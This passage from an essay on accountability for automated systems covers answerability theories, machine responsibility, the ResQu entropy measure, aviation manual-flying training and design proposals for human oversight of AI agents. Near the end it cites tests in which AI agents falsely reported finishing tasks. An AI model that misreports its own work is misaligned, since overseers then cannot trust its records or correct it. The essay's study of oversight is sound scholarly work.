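The family might also say that an explanation is not enough. Kiener accepts that blame is appropriate if the answers reveal that someone was at fault, but he reasonably asks what it would add if they do not. The widow who wanted a jury to hold Boeing accountable had good reason to want more than an explanation, because Boeing had admitted that employees misled the regulator. The worker's family has no such evidence and could get it only by asking the people involved to explain themselves.

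Kiener sees the number of answerable people as a more serious difficulty. The family cannot realistically question everyone, and it would be arbitrary to pick a few. One solution is for someone to volunteer. Kiener (2022) argued that suitably placed people can make themselves responsible for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they are. Critics found it odd that a declaration could create responsibility from nothing. His later theory avoids this objection, because the volunteer is already answerable and only gives others permission to question them first.

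The aircraft's manufacturer could volunteer in this way, which would give the family one place to go. But this would be of little use if the manufacturer sent a spokesperson who did not know why the engineers had left out a detector.

Trystan Goetze reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, published on the Blog of the APA. Parents apologise and make amends for a child's behaviour even when they could not control it, because being a parent is part of who they are. Goetze argues that a professional role ties developers and users to their systems in a comparable way, so they should explain a system's decisions, apologise for its errors and repair them. If nobody can explain how the system decides, they should replace it.

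### Why not hold the machine responsible?

Goetze quotes a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which said that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Most philosophers still agree that computers cannot be held accountable.

Their usual reason is that responsibility requires more than acting independently. AI Futures gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat, stores the map and finds a way over a high threshold. It acts by itself but cannot understand a moral reason. A person told to get vaccinated to protect others can understand why and work out when the advice does not apply. They can also reflect on their own attitudes and change them. The landing system can do neither, so it cannot consider whether speed should matter less when someone is on the runway.

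Holding a machine responsible would also achieve little. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes accountability aimed at an AI agent as "conceptually incomplete", because the agent cannot understand or experience the consequences. Engineers can correct the landing system or remove it from service, but doing so does not punish it.

Current language models can explain the purpose of a piece of moral advice and identify exceptions to it, so a test based on what a machine can say no longer excludes them from moral responsibility. Opponents of machine responsibility have to argue instead that such a model does not really understand the reasons it gives, or has no attitudes of its own to reflect on. Both claims are plausible, but less obvious than they are for a vacuum cleaner.

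Some philosophers accept a form of machine responsibility. According to Danaher, Tigard thinks it may be appropriate to attribute some kinds of responsibility to some machines. Christian List compares certain AI systems to group agents such as companies, which people hold responsible even though a company has no mind in the ordinary sense. *The Accountability Horizon* also names Luciano Floridi, Jeff Sanders and Mark Coeckelbergh as supporters of theories that do not centre on humans. It cites evidence that ordinary people spread responsibility across humans and AI.

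The comparison with companies has an important weakness, because a company has money to pay damages and people who can feel ashamed and change its policies, while a landing system has neither. A law could require each machine to carry its own insurance, but people would have to pay for it, and the law could make those people liable instead.

List's approach would be more useful if there were nobody to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that someone could already set up an AI agent to trade shares from bank accounts it controls, and the agent might continue for a long time without human oversight. If its owner had disappeared, a claim against the agent's own money might be the only one available. An aircraft, by contrast, has a registered owner and a known manufacturer, so blaming its landing system would mostly help them avoid questions.

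### Measuring the human share

None of these theories quantifies responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of causal responsibility, meaning how much a person contributes to what a system does. They distinguish this from moral responsibility, legal liability and the duties that come with a role.

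Their measure uses entropy, a standard mathematical measure of uncertainty. The outcome of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. The human share is:

**uncertainty left in the outcome once the automation's information is known ÷ total uncertainty in the outcome**

The human share of responsibility is zero if the automation's information is enough to predict the outcome every time, and one if the information is no help.

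Suppose the landing system has a supervisor on the ground who can change its choice of runway. Over many emergencies it recommends each of two runways equally often. The supervisor usually accepts the recommendation but picks the other runway at random 5% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. Before anyone knows the recommendation, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit.
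2. Once the recommendation is known, the outcome will match it with a probability of 0.95 and differ with a probability of 0.05. The remaining uncertainty is 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05), which is 0.070 + 0.216, or about 0.286 bits.
3. Dividing 0.286 by 1 gives a human share of about 0.29.

The share is much larger than 5% because entropy measures how unpredictable the supervisor makes the outcome, not how often they intervene.

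Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless, while a human decides whether to fire. In their example, the human share fell below 20% when the automation was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from harmless objects. The share was the same whether the human had to approve each attack or could only stop it, though the model ignores time pressure. They concluded that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee that the person has much influence.

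One objection is that the measure counts random error as responsibility. The supervisor in the example has no reason to change the runway but still gets a share of 0.29. This happens because Douer and Meyer assume no noise inside the combined system, so they attribute all the uncertainty that the automation does not explain to the human.

To test the objection, suppose that the landing system recommends the better runway 95% of the time, and is equally likely to be wrong about either one. Five supervisors would score as follows:

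| What the supervisor does | Human share | Better runway chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the recommendation | 0 | 95% |
| Changes 5% of recommendations at random | 0.29 | 90.5% |
| Changes only the 5% that are wrong | 0.29 | 100% |
| Ignores the system and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Always chooses the opposite runway | 0 | 5% |

The careless supervisor and the perfect one get the same score, and the one who tosses a coin gets the highest score possible. The one who always chooses the runway the system didn't recommend changes every outcome but scores zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the result. A zero also doesn't show whether the supervisor was paying attention. If the system never made a mistake, a supervisor who was asleep would score the same as one who checked every recommendation carefully and agreed.

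Douer and Meyer could reply that a random mistake is still a cause. If the supervisor's slip sends the aircraft to the wrong runway, the slip affected the outcome. Their weapon example also assumes a rational person who knows how good the automation is and would not override it at random. Under that assumption, they prove that the person's share of responsibility rises as their own ability to identify targets improves.

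The reply defends the measure as a description of causes, but real supervisors make random mistakes. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who uses the score to judge how good a supervisor is or how much blame they deserve. A regulator could still use the score as a warning, since a score near zero is a reason to check whether the supervisor is doing anything useful. The regulator would also need to know whether the supervisor's changes improved the outcomes.

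In the original case, with an unconscious pilot and no supervisor, the human share is zero. The formula counts the engineers' rule as part of the automation and leaves out the engineers themselves, so this zero is not a responsibility gap. The formula also averages over many possible events, so it cannot divide responsibility for one death.

Douer and Meyer describe an older model that does deal with single events. It gives each person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made the difference. If either a detector or a radio would have saved the worker, the engineers and the airfield manager each made the difference on their own, so N is zero and each scores 1. If saving the worker required both, N is one and each scores a half. The scores in the first case add up to two, so they are not shares of a fixed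 total.

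## Design proposals for keeping human judgement in automated systems

When a supervisor has almost no influence over what a system does, the system's designers can try to restore that influence or remove the supervisor. Most proposals try to restore it, either by keeping operators skilled and informed or by having people decide the important questions before the system acts. Aviation has long experience with such remedies because pilots remain responsible for flights they seldom fly by hand.

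### Practising without the autopilot

The obvious remedy for pilots' fading skill is to fly by hand more often. NBAA (2013), the American business aviation association, reported FAA advice to do this in "low-workload conditions", including in cruise outside RVSM airspace. The FAA's *SAFO 17007* (2017), a safety alert, listed what pilots need to know for manual flight, such as how an aircraft performs at high and low altitude. The FAA's *Survey of Industry’s Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2021) aimed to find out how American airlines had used that advice.

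The 2022 guidance that the FAA now lists as active leaves each decision about manual flying to the captain, who should weigh the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. The FAA advises airlines against fixed quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. A quota could push a tired crew to fly by hand into a busy airport, but without one, pilots who dislike hand flying can keep putting it off.

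What pilots practise probably matters more than how many hours they practise. Inside Science reports that in the simulator study by Casner's team, the more serious problems appeared when the researchers turned off every aid, including the flight director's crossbars. Werfelman reports that hand control stayed strong even among pilots who said they seldom practised it. A pilot who flies by hand but follows the crossbars therefore mainly practises the skills that last longest. In its guidance, the FAA encourages pilots to fly with different combinations of systems switched off, including the flight director.

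*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* links the loss of Air France flight 447 to later advice that pilots practise manual flying. But ordinary flights cannot provide the high-altitude practice the crew lacked, because pilots keep the autopilot on in level cruise at those altitudes under the guidance for reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM) airspace. They have to get that practice in a simulator. US airlines must now train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings and to recover from a stall.

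The FAA also recommends continuing a simulated emergency until the aircraft has landed. In its example, the stabiliser trim runs away and the crew cannot fix it, so they have to diagnose the problem, work through the checklists and land an aircraft that handles badly. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 would have passed an exercise that ended with the cutoff switches, but after using the switches they could not turn the hand wheel. Training that continued to the landing would have been valuable preparation for them.

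Such training takes simulator time, and hand flying adds to the workload on normal flights. Casner and colleagues identified which skills were weak but did not test whether extra practice restores them, so the argument for more training relies largely on past accidents.

### Showing the crew what the automation is doing

Pilots can also lose track of automation that is working normally. The FAA uses the term "unintended autoflight state" for when the automation guides the aircraft in a way the pilots do not want, whether or not anything has failed. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a 2026 article on aviation's lessons for medicine, cites the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013 as a sign that the problem persists. The pilots had unintentionally put the automatic thrust control into a mode that did not maintain their speed, and the aircraft hit a seawall short of the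 runway.

Airlines can train crews to anticipate and check each mode change, and designers can give them fewer modes to learn. In its 2025 framework, the FAA asks for automation whose behaviour is "predictable and unambiguous" from the pilot's point of view.

An accurate display can still fail to reveal a mistake. If a pilot enters the wrong weight, the screen will show the weight that was entered. The FAA's 2022 guidance cites a sample of errors in entering data or using automated systems, 44% of which pilots failed to notice. The FAA therefore wants pilots to check roughly whether a figure is reasonable and to check each other's entries. A pilot flying alone would have nobody else to check the entries.

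Accidents provide some evidence that better displays would help. A plain message about the airspeed would probably have helped the crew of flight 447, but they already had too many messages and alerts to take in. A new message is most useful if designers also remove or delay less important ones.

Displays could also help operators judge how far to trust a system. The NASA engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner suggest in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy* that Uber's safety driver looked away because the car had seldom needed her help. They would design systems to give operators a more accurate sense of how reliable the automation is, while keeping them busy enough to stay engaged. Uber's software could have warned the driver that it was unsure, since it kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg for several seconds before the crash. An early chime might have made the driver look up, but it would also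 have sounded for many harmless objects, and she might have learned to ignore it.

### Handing over control gradually

An autopilot that disconnects suddenly gives the crew all the work at the worst moment. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, recommend shared control, in which a person and a machine operate the controls together. They also suggest that if a driver stops paying attention, the car could draw their attention back to driving or switch to a safe fallback. Engineers have applied shared control to automated cars and robot-assisted surgery, but the paper reports no trial of its own.

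The autopilot on flight 447 could not continue as before without valid airspeed readings. In principle, it could have held the nose at a steady angle, which an aircraft can measure without its Pitot probes, while the crew worked out what was wrong and the ice cleared. But engineers would then have to decide when automation should keep flying with some of its data missing or false, and the 737 MAX crashes show how dangerous a wrong decision can be.

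Handovers between pilots need a clear procedure too. The FAA recommends that the pilot giving up control says so, the other pilot confirms it, and the first repeats it and looks to check that the other has the controls. On flight 447, the pilot flying took the controls back without saying anything. The procedure makes clear who is flying, but doesn't require the first pilot to pass on what the other needs to know. The captain of Lion Air flight 610 could have followed it and still not told his co-pilot how much he had been trimming.

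### Giving information and leaving the choice to people

Designers can also have the computer gather information and leave the choice to the flight crew. The FAA distinguishes "information automation", such as a fuel calculation, from automation that controls the aircraft. If a flight had to divert, a computer could list the airports within range, with their weather and runway lengths, without recommending one. The captain would keep practising a difficult judgement and would be responsible for a choice they had actually made.

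This takes time, so it works much better for a diversion than for an imminent collision. It may also lead to worse decisions. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people who had a choice of actions did worse than those whose software offered only the right one.

People may also stop making a choice that is formally theirs. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn warned of this in *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992), using the example of APACHE, a system that could help intensive-care staff decide when to withdraw life support. If staff got used to following its predictions, a doctor might find it hard to challenge one, and the prediction would in effect determine whether the patient lived.

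Friedman and Kahn argued that only people can be morally responsible, because computers have no intentions. They therefore opposed designs that reduce people to a mechanical role or present a computer as if it had intentions. In 2025, the FAA similarly told designers to avoid terms such as "teaming" and "assistant", which can mislead pilots about what a system can do. Changing the words is easy, but it does little to help a doctor who lacks the time or standing to disagree with the computer.

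### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is an attempt to say when a person's control over a machine is real. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a philosophical theory in 2018, with two conditions that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues restate:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
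- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects.

Tracking means the system's behaviour changes when the reasons change. The mercury in a thermometer, for example, rises with the temperature but not with the humidity, so it tracks only temperature.

An autopilot tracks the height the crew selects, so if the captain chooses a lower height because a passenger is ill, the aircraft descends. But the autopilot may not track the broader reasons behind a flight, such as getting everyone to their destination alive. Baum and colleagues describe a similar problem with cars, which can respond correctly to every reason to brake or merge and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

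The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track the reasons that count for or against an action, regardless of what its user wants. In an extreme case, the autopilot on Germanwings flight 9525 descended towards 100 feet as the co-pilot had instructed. It tracked what he wanted but did not respond to the relevant moral reasons, which were the lives of the other 149 people on board.

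An autopilot usually meets the tracing condition, because its engineers and trained pilots understand it. But the condition is too easy to satisfy, because it requires only one person with the right understanding, who may be a designer far from the aircraft. Airbus's engineers could understand how an A330 behaves without its flight-envelope protection, while the crew of Air France flight 447 failed to recognise that their aircraft had stalled.

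Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four more specific properties from these conditions for engineers to work with. The table applies them to the autopilot.

| Property | Where an airliner's autopilot passes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The system has explicit limits on where it can and ought to operate, and stays within them | It disconnects when it has no valid speed | It accepted a target of 100 feet over the Alps |
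| People and the machine have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's limits | Displays show the selected height and the active mode | On flight 447, no message identified the speed readings as the problem |
| People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility | Pilots can disconnect it | Flight 447's co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude |
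| Its actions have clear links to the decisions of people who know they are responsible | The captain is in command, and recorders preserve the crew's inputs | A court took 17 years to link the crash to Airbus's rating of the probe failure |

The property about ability and authority is the most useful because it limits people's responsibility to what they have the authority to control, and their authority to what they are able to control. Aviation law gives the pilot in command authority to match the responsibility, but a law cannot give the pilot the ability. If an airline has not trained its pilots for a particular handover, the airline is at fault under this property.

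Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest flight-envelope protection as a model for keeping other systems within their limits. It works in an aircraft because engineers can measure the wing's angle to the air. The researchers acknowledge that moral limits are harder to enforce, because people disagree about them and nobody can measure them in the same way. The protection also depends on sensors, and flight 447 lost it when its sensors failed.

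The four properties came from discussions among engineers, philosophers, designers and computer scientists, not from experiments. The group considers each one necessary but does not think the four are sufficient together, and it does not say how much of each is enough. Meeting them would require a good deal of training, consultation and record-keeping from a company. It also would not stop people from using their control badly. The officials behind Robodebt, for example, had plenty of control over its software.

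### Setting rules before an AI agent acts

Some AI agents act too often for anyone to review each action. In September 2026, Baum and colleagues proposed that people oversee such agents mainly before and after the agents act. The user would first write down the agent's aims, its limits, and when it must refer a matter to a person. Afterwards, the user would inspect what the agent did and revise the instructions.

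The proposal starts from Thomas Sheridan's older account of supervision, which divides the work into planning a task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Bainbridge pointed out that monitoring is the part people do worst. Baum and colleagues therefore would have people spend most of their effort on planning, teaching and learning, and intervene only in cases that meet the conditions for referral.

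Their example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It processes dozens of items an hour, so if she approved each one she would save no time. Her instructions would cover four things, illustrated here with simple rules:

- **Purposes:** answer routine messages and arrange meetings.
- **Limits:** decline unsolicited media requests, and never agree to a new deadline.
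- **Considerations:** students need supervision, and unpublished work is confidential.
- **Conditions for referral:** ask her about unfamiliar kinds of request, or when unsure.

Suppose in one week the agent accepts 16 of 20 meeting requests from collaborators, 8 of 10 from journalists and 4 of 20 from students (invented figures). Each refusal has a good explanation. Students tend to ask at short notice, when collaborators and journalists have already taken the free times. But together the refusals leave most students without supervision, which she would never have approved.

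She would see this only by looking at the whole week. She could then reserve some hours for students and tell the agent to alert her if it declines more than half of their requests. The same kind of review would show if the agent had circulated a confidential, unpublished paper widely by sending it to half a dozen colleagues, even if it had a good reason each time. A limit on the total number of times it can send the paper would catch this, but a check on each message might not.

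Baum and colleagues do not want the instructions to become a rigid list, because most rules have exceptions. The researcher would normally decline an unsolicited media request, but not if it came from an old collaborator writing as a journalist. She cannot foresee every such case, so inspection and revision are essential.

Who should explain a failure depends on its cause. The researcher answers for it if her instructions left out something important or if she did not read the records. The company that supplied the agent answers for it if the agent ignored clear instructions. If everyone acted reasonably and harm still followed, the researcher owes an explanation but is not at fault.

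Baum and colleagues raise the objection that the paperwork could create an illusion of control. A company could keep detailed instructions and a regular inspection schedule without changing anything the agent does. They reply that their requirements make empty oversight easier to detect, but admit that the requirements cannot prevent it. Ministers drew similar false reassurance from the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt.

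Moral luck is another difficulty. Two researchers could write equally careful instructions, and only one might meet a case that neither had foreseen. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal shifts this luck without removing it. They answer that both researchers owe the same explanation for what their agents do, and that the unlucky one has an excuse if she could not reasonably have anticipated the case. This is fair to her, but someone must judge what she should have anticipated after the case has occurred, when the answer will look more obvious than it did beforehand.

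The proposal also takes a lot of the user's time, and her employer's rules may restrict what she can write. Baum and colleagues limit it to one person supervising one or more agents, so it does not yet cover a government department or agents that negotiate with each other.

No trial has yet shown that the whole method works. Inspection requires accurate records, and Baum and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. They conclude that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until it can meet their conditions. Aviation gives some reason to think that judgement exercised in advance can work, since the developers of ACAS X set its priorities before any flight. But they could test those priorities in simulated encounters. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft instructions in a similar way, which would be worth the expense for an agent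 that can do serious harm.

### Proposals for the people affected

Better instructions for an agent give its user more control, but they do little for a student whose request the agent declines. Proposals to help people in that position include disclosure, a say in the design and an alternative without automation.

Disclosure is usually the cheapest proposal. Morris and colleagues imagine a student who buys a drone to film a parade. The seller guarantees its safety without mentioning that it often loses navigation, and it falls on a musician in the band. They call this a moral hazard because the seller took a risk whose consequences fell on others. They would require sellers to reveal known defects and hold them liable for irresponsible behaviour.

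They also argue that a buyer who accepts a product "as is", after being told honestly about its faults, takes on responsibility for it. That may be fair to Billy, but Melissa bought nothing. Disclosure would have protected her only if it had persuaded Billy not to fly, so she also needs a right to compensation. Warning signs on experimental cars have a similar limit. Morris and colleagues note that people ignore signs they see often, and a pedestrian who reads one still has to cross the road.

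The public could also be given a say over a system's values at an earlier stage. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend that designers hold interviews and workshops with the people affected to learn which values are at stake. In their hiring example, an employer may want more applicants and less discrimination, while applicants want control over how they present themselves. A workshop can reveal that conflict, but someone still has to resolve it. Waymo has invited public comments on its cars. Morris and colleagues think this is probably useful but are unsure what the company should ask or how it should follow up.

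Baum and colleagues add that people can challenge a system only if they have a recognised right to do so and the resources to exercise that right. Consulting a passengers' organisation would have improved the European study of single-pilot flying at little cost, although passengers would have needed expert help to question the manufacturers' evidence.

The most far-reaching proposal is to offer a non-automated alternative, because it lets people refuse the automated system. The White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) proposed that people should be able to opt out in favour of a human "where appropriate". Air traffic controllers already do something similar when they make extra room for an aircraft whose automatic altitude control has failed in RVSM airspace. This works because such failures are rare. If many aircraft needed twice the space, the airspace would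 hold far fewer.

A benefits office would have the same difficulty with staffing. It would need enough caseworkers for everyone who might refuse the automated system, even if few people did. With few refusals, the caseworkers would get little practice and their skills could fade, as pilots' skills do. The office could avoid this by giving them a regular share of ordinary cases. That would cost more, but it would also give the office human decisions to compare with the computer's.

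### The case for removing the operator

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but for some tasks a human only adds mistakes. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require oversight when a person's involvement brings no real benefit.

A human reviewer can make an automated system less accurate. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. If a reviewer corrects 30 of those errors but also overturns 50 correct decisions, the number of errors rises to 120. Review would have reduced errors only if the reviewer had overturned fewer than 30 correct decisions.

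These invented figures don't reflect how serious each error is. If one of the 30 corrections saves a life and the 50 new mistakes each cause a short delay, the reviewer is still worth having. An organisation therefore has to compare the harm done with and without the reviewer, not just the number of errors.

Removing the operator also requires a much more capable machine. The FAA recognises that once a task is autonomous, pilots find it difficult or impossible to handle situations that the designers did not anticipate. Waymo's record suggests that cars can operate without a driver on city streets, but its cars' errors in freeway construction zones show why a company has to prove this separately for each setting.

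Removing the operator helps accountability because no operator is left to take the blame. The FAA wants one "system integrator" to take responsibility for the entire aircraft system, including ground stations and outside suppliers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a named company responsible for how a self-driving car behaves. Making one company responsible works only if it controls the whole system and can pay for the harm the system causes.

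Uber's arrangement in Tempe had the disadvantages of both approaches, because it relied on a driver to correct the software but gave her little support. Faas and colleagues warn against "pseudo-choices", which make an operator look responsible without letting them prevent harm. If an operator has only pseudo-choices, it is fairer to remove the operator and name the company responsible than to keep someone there to be blamed.
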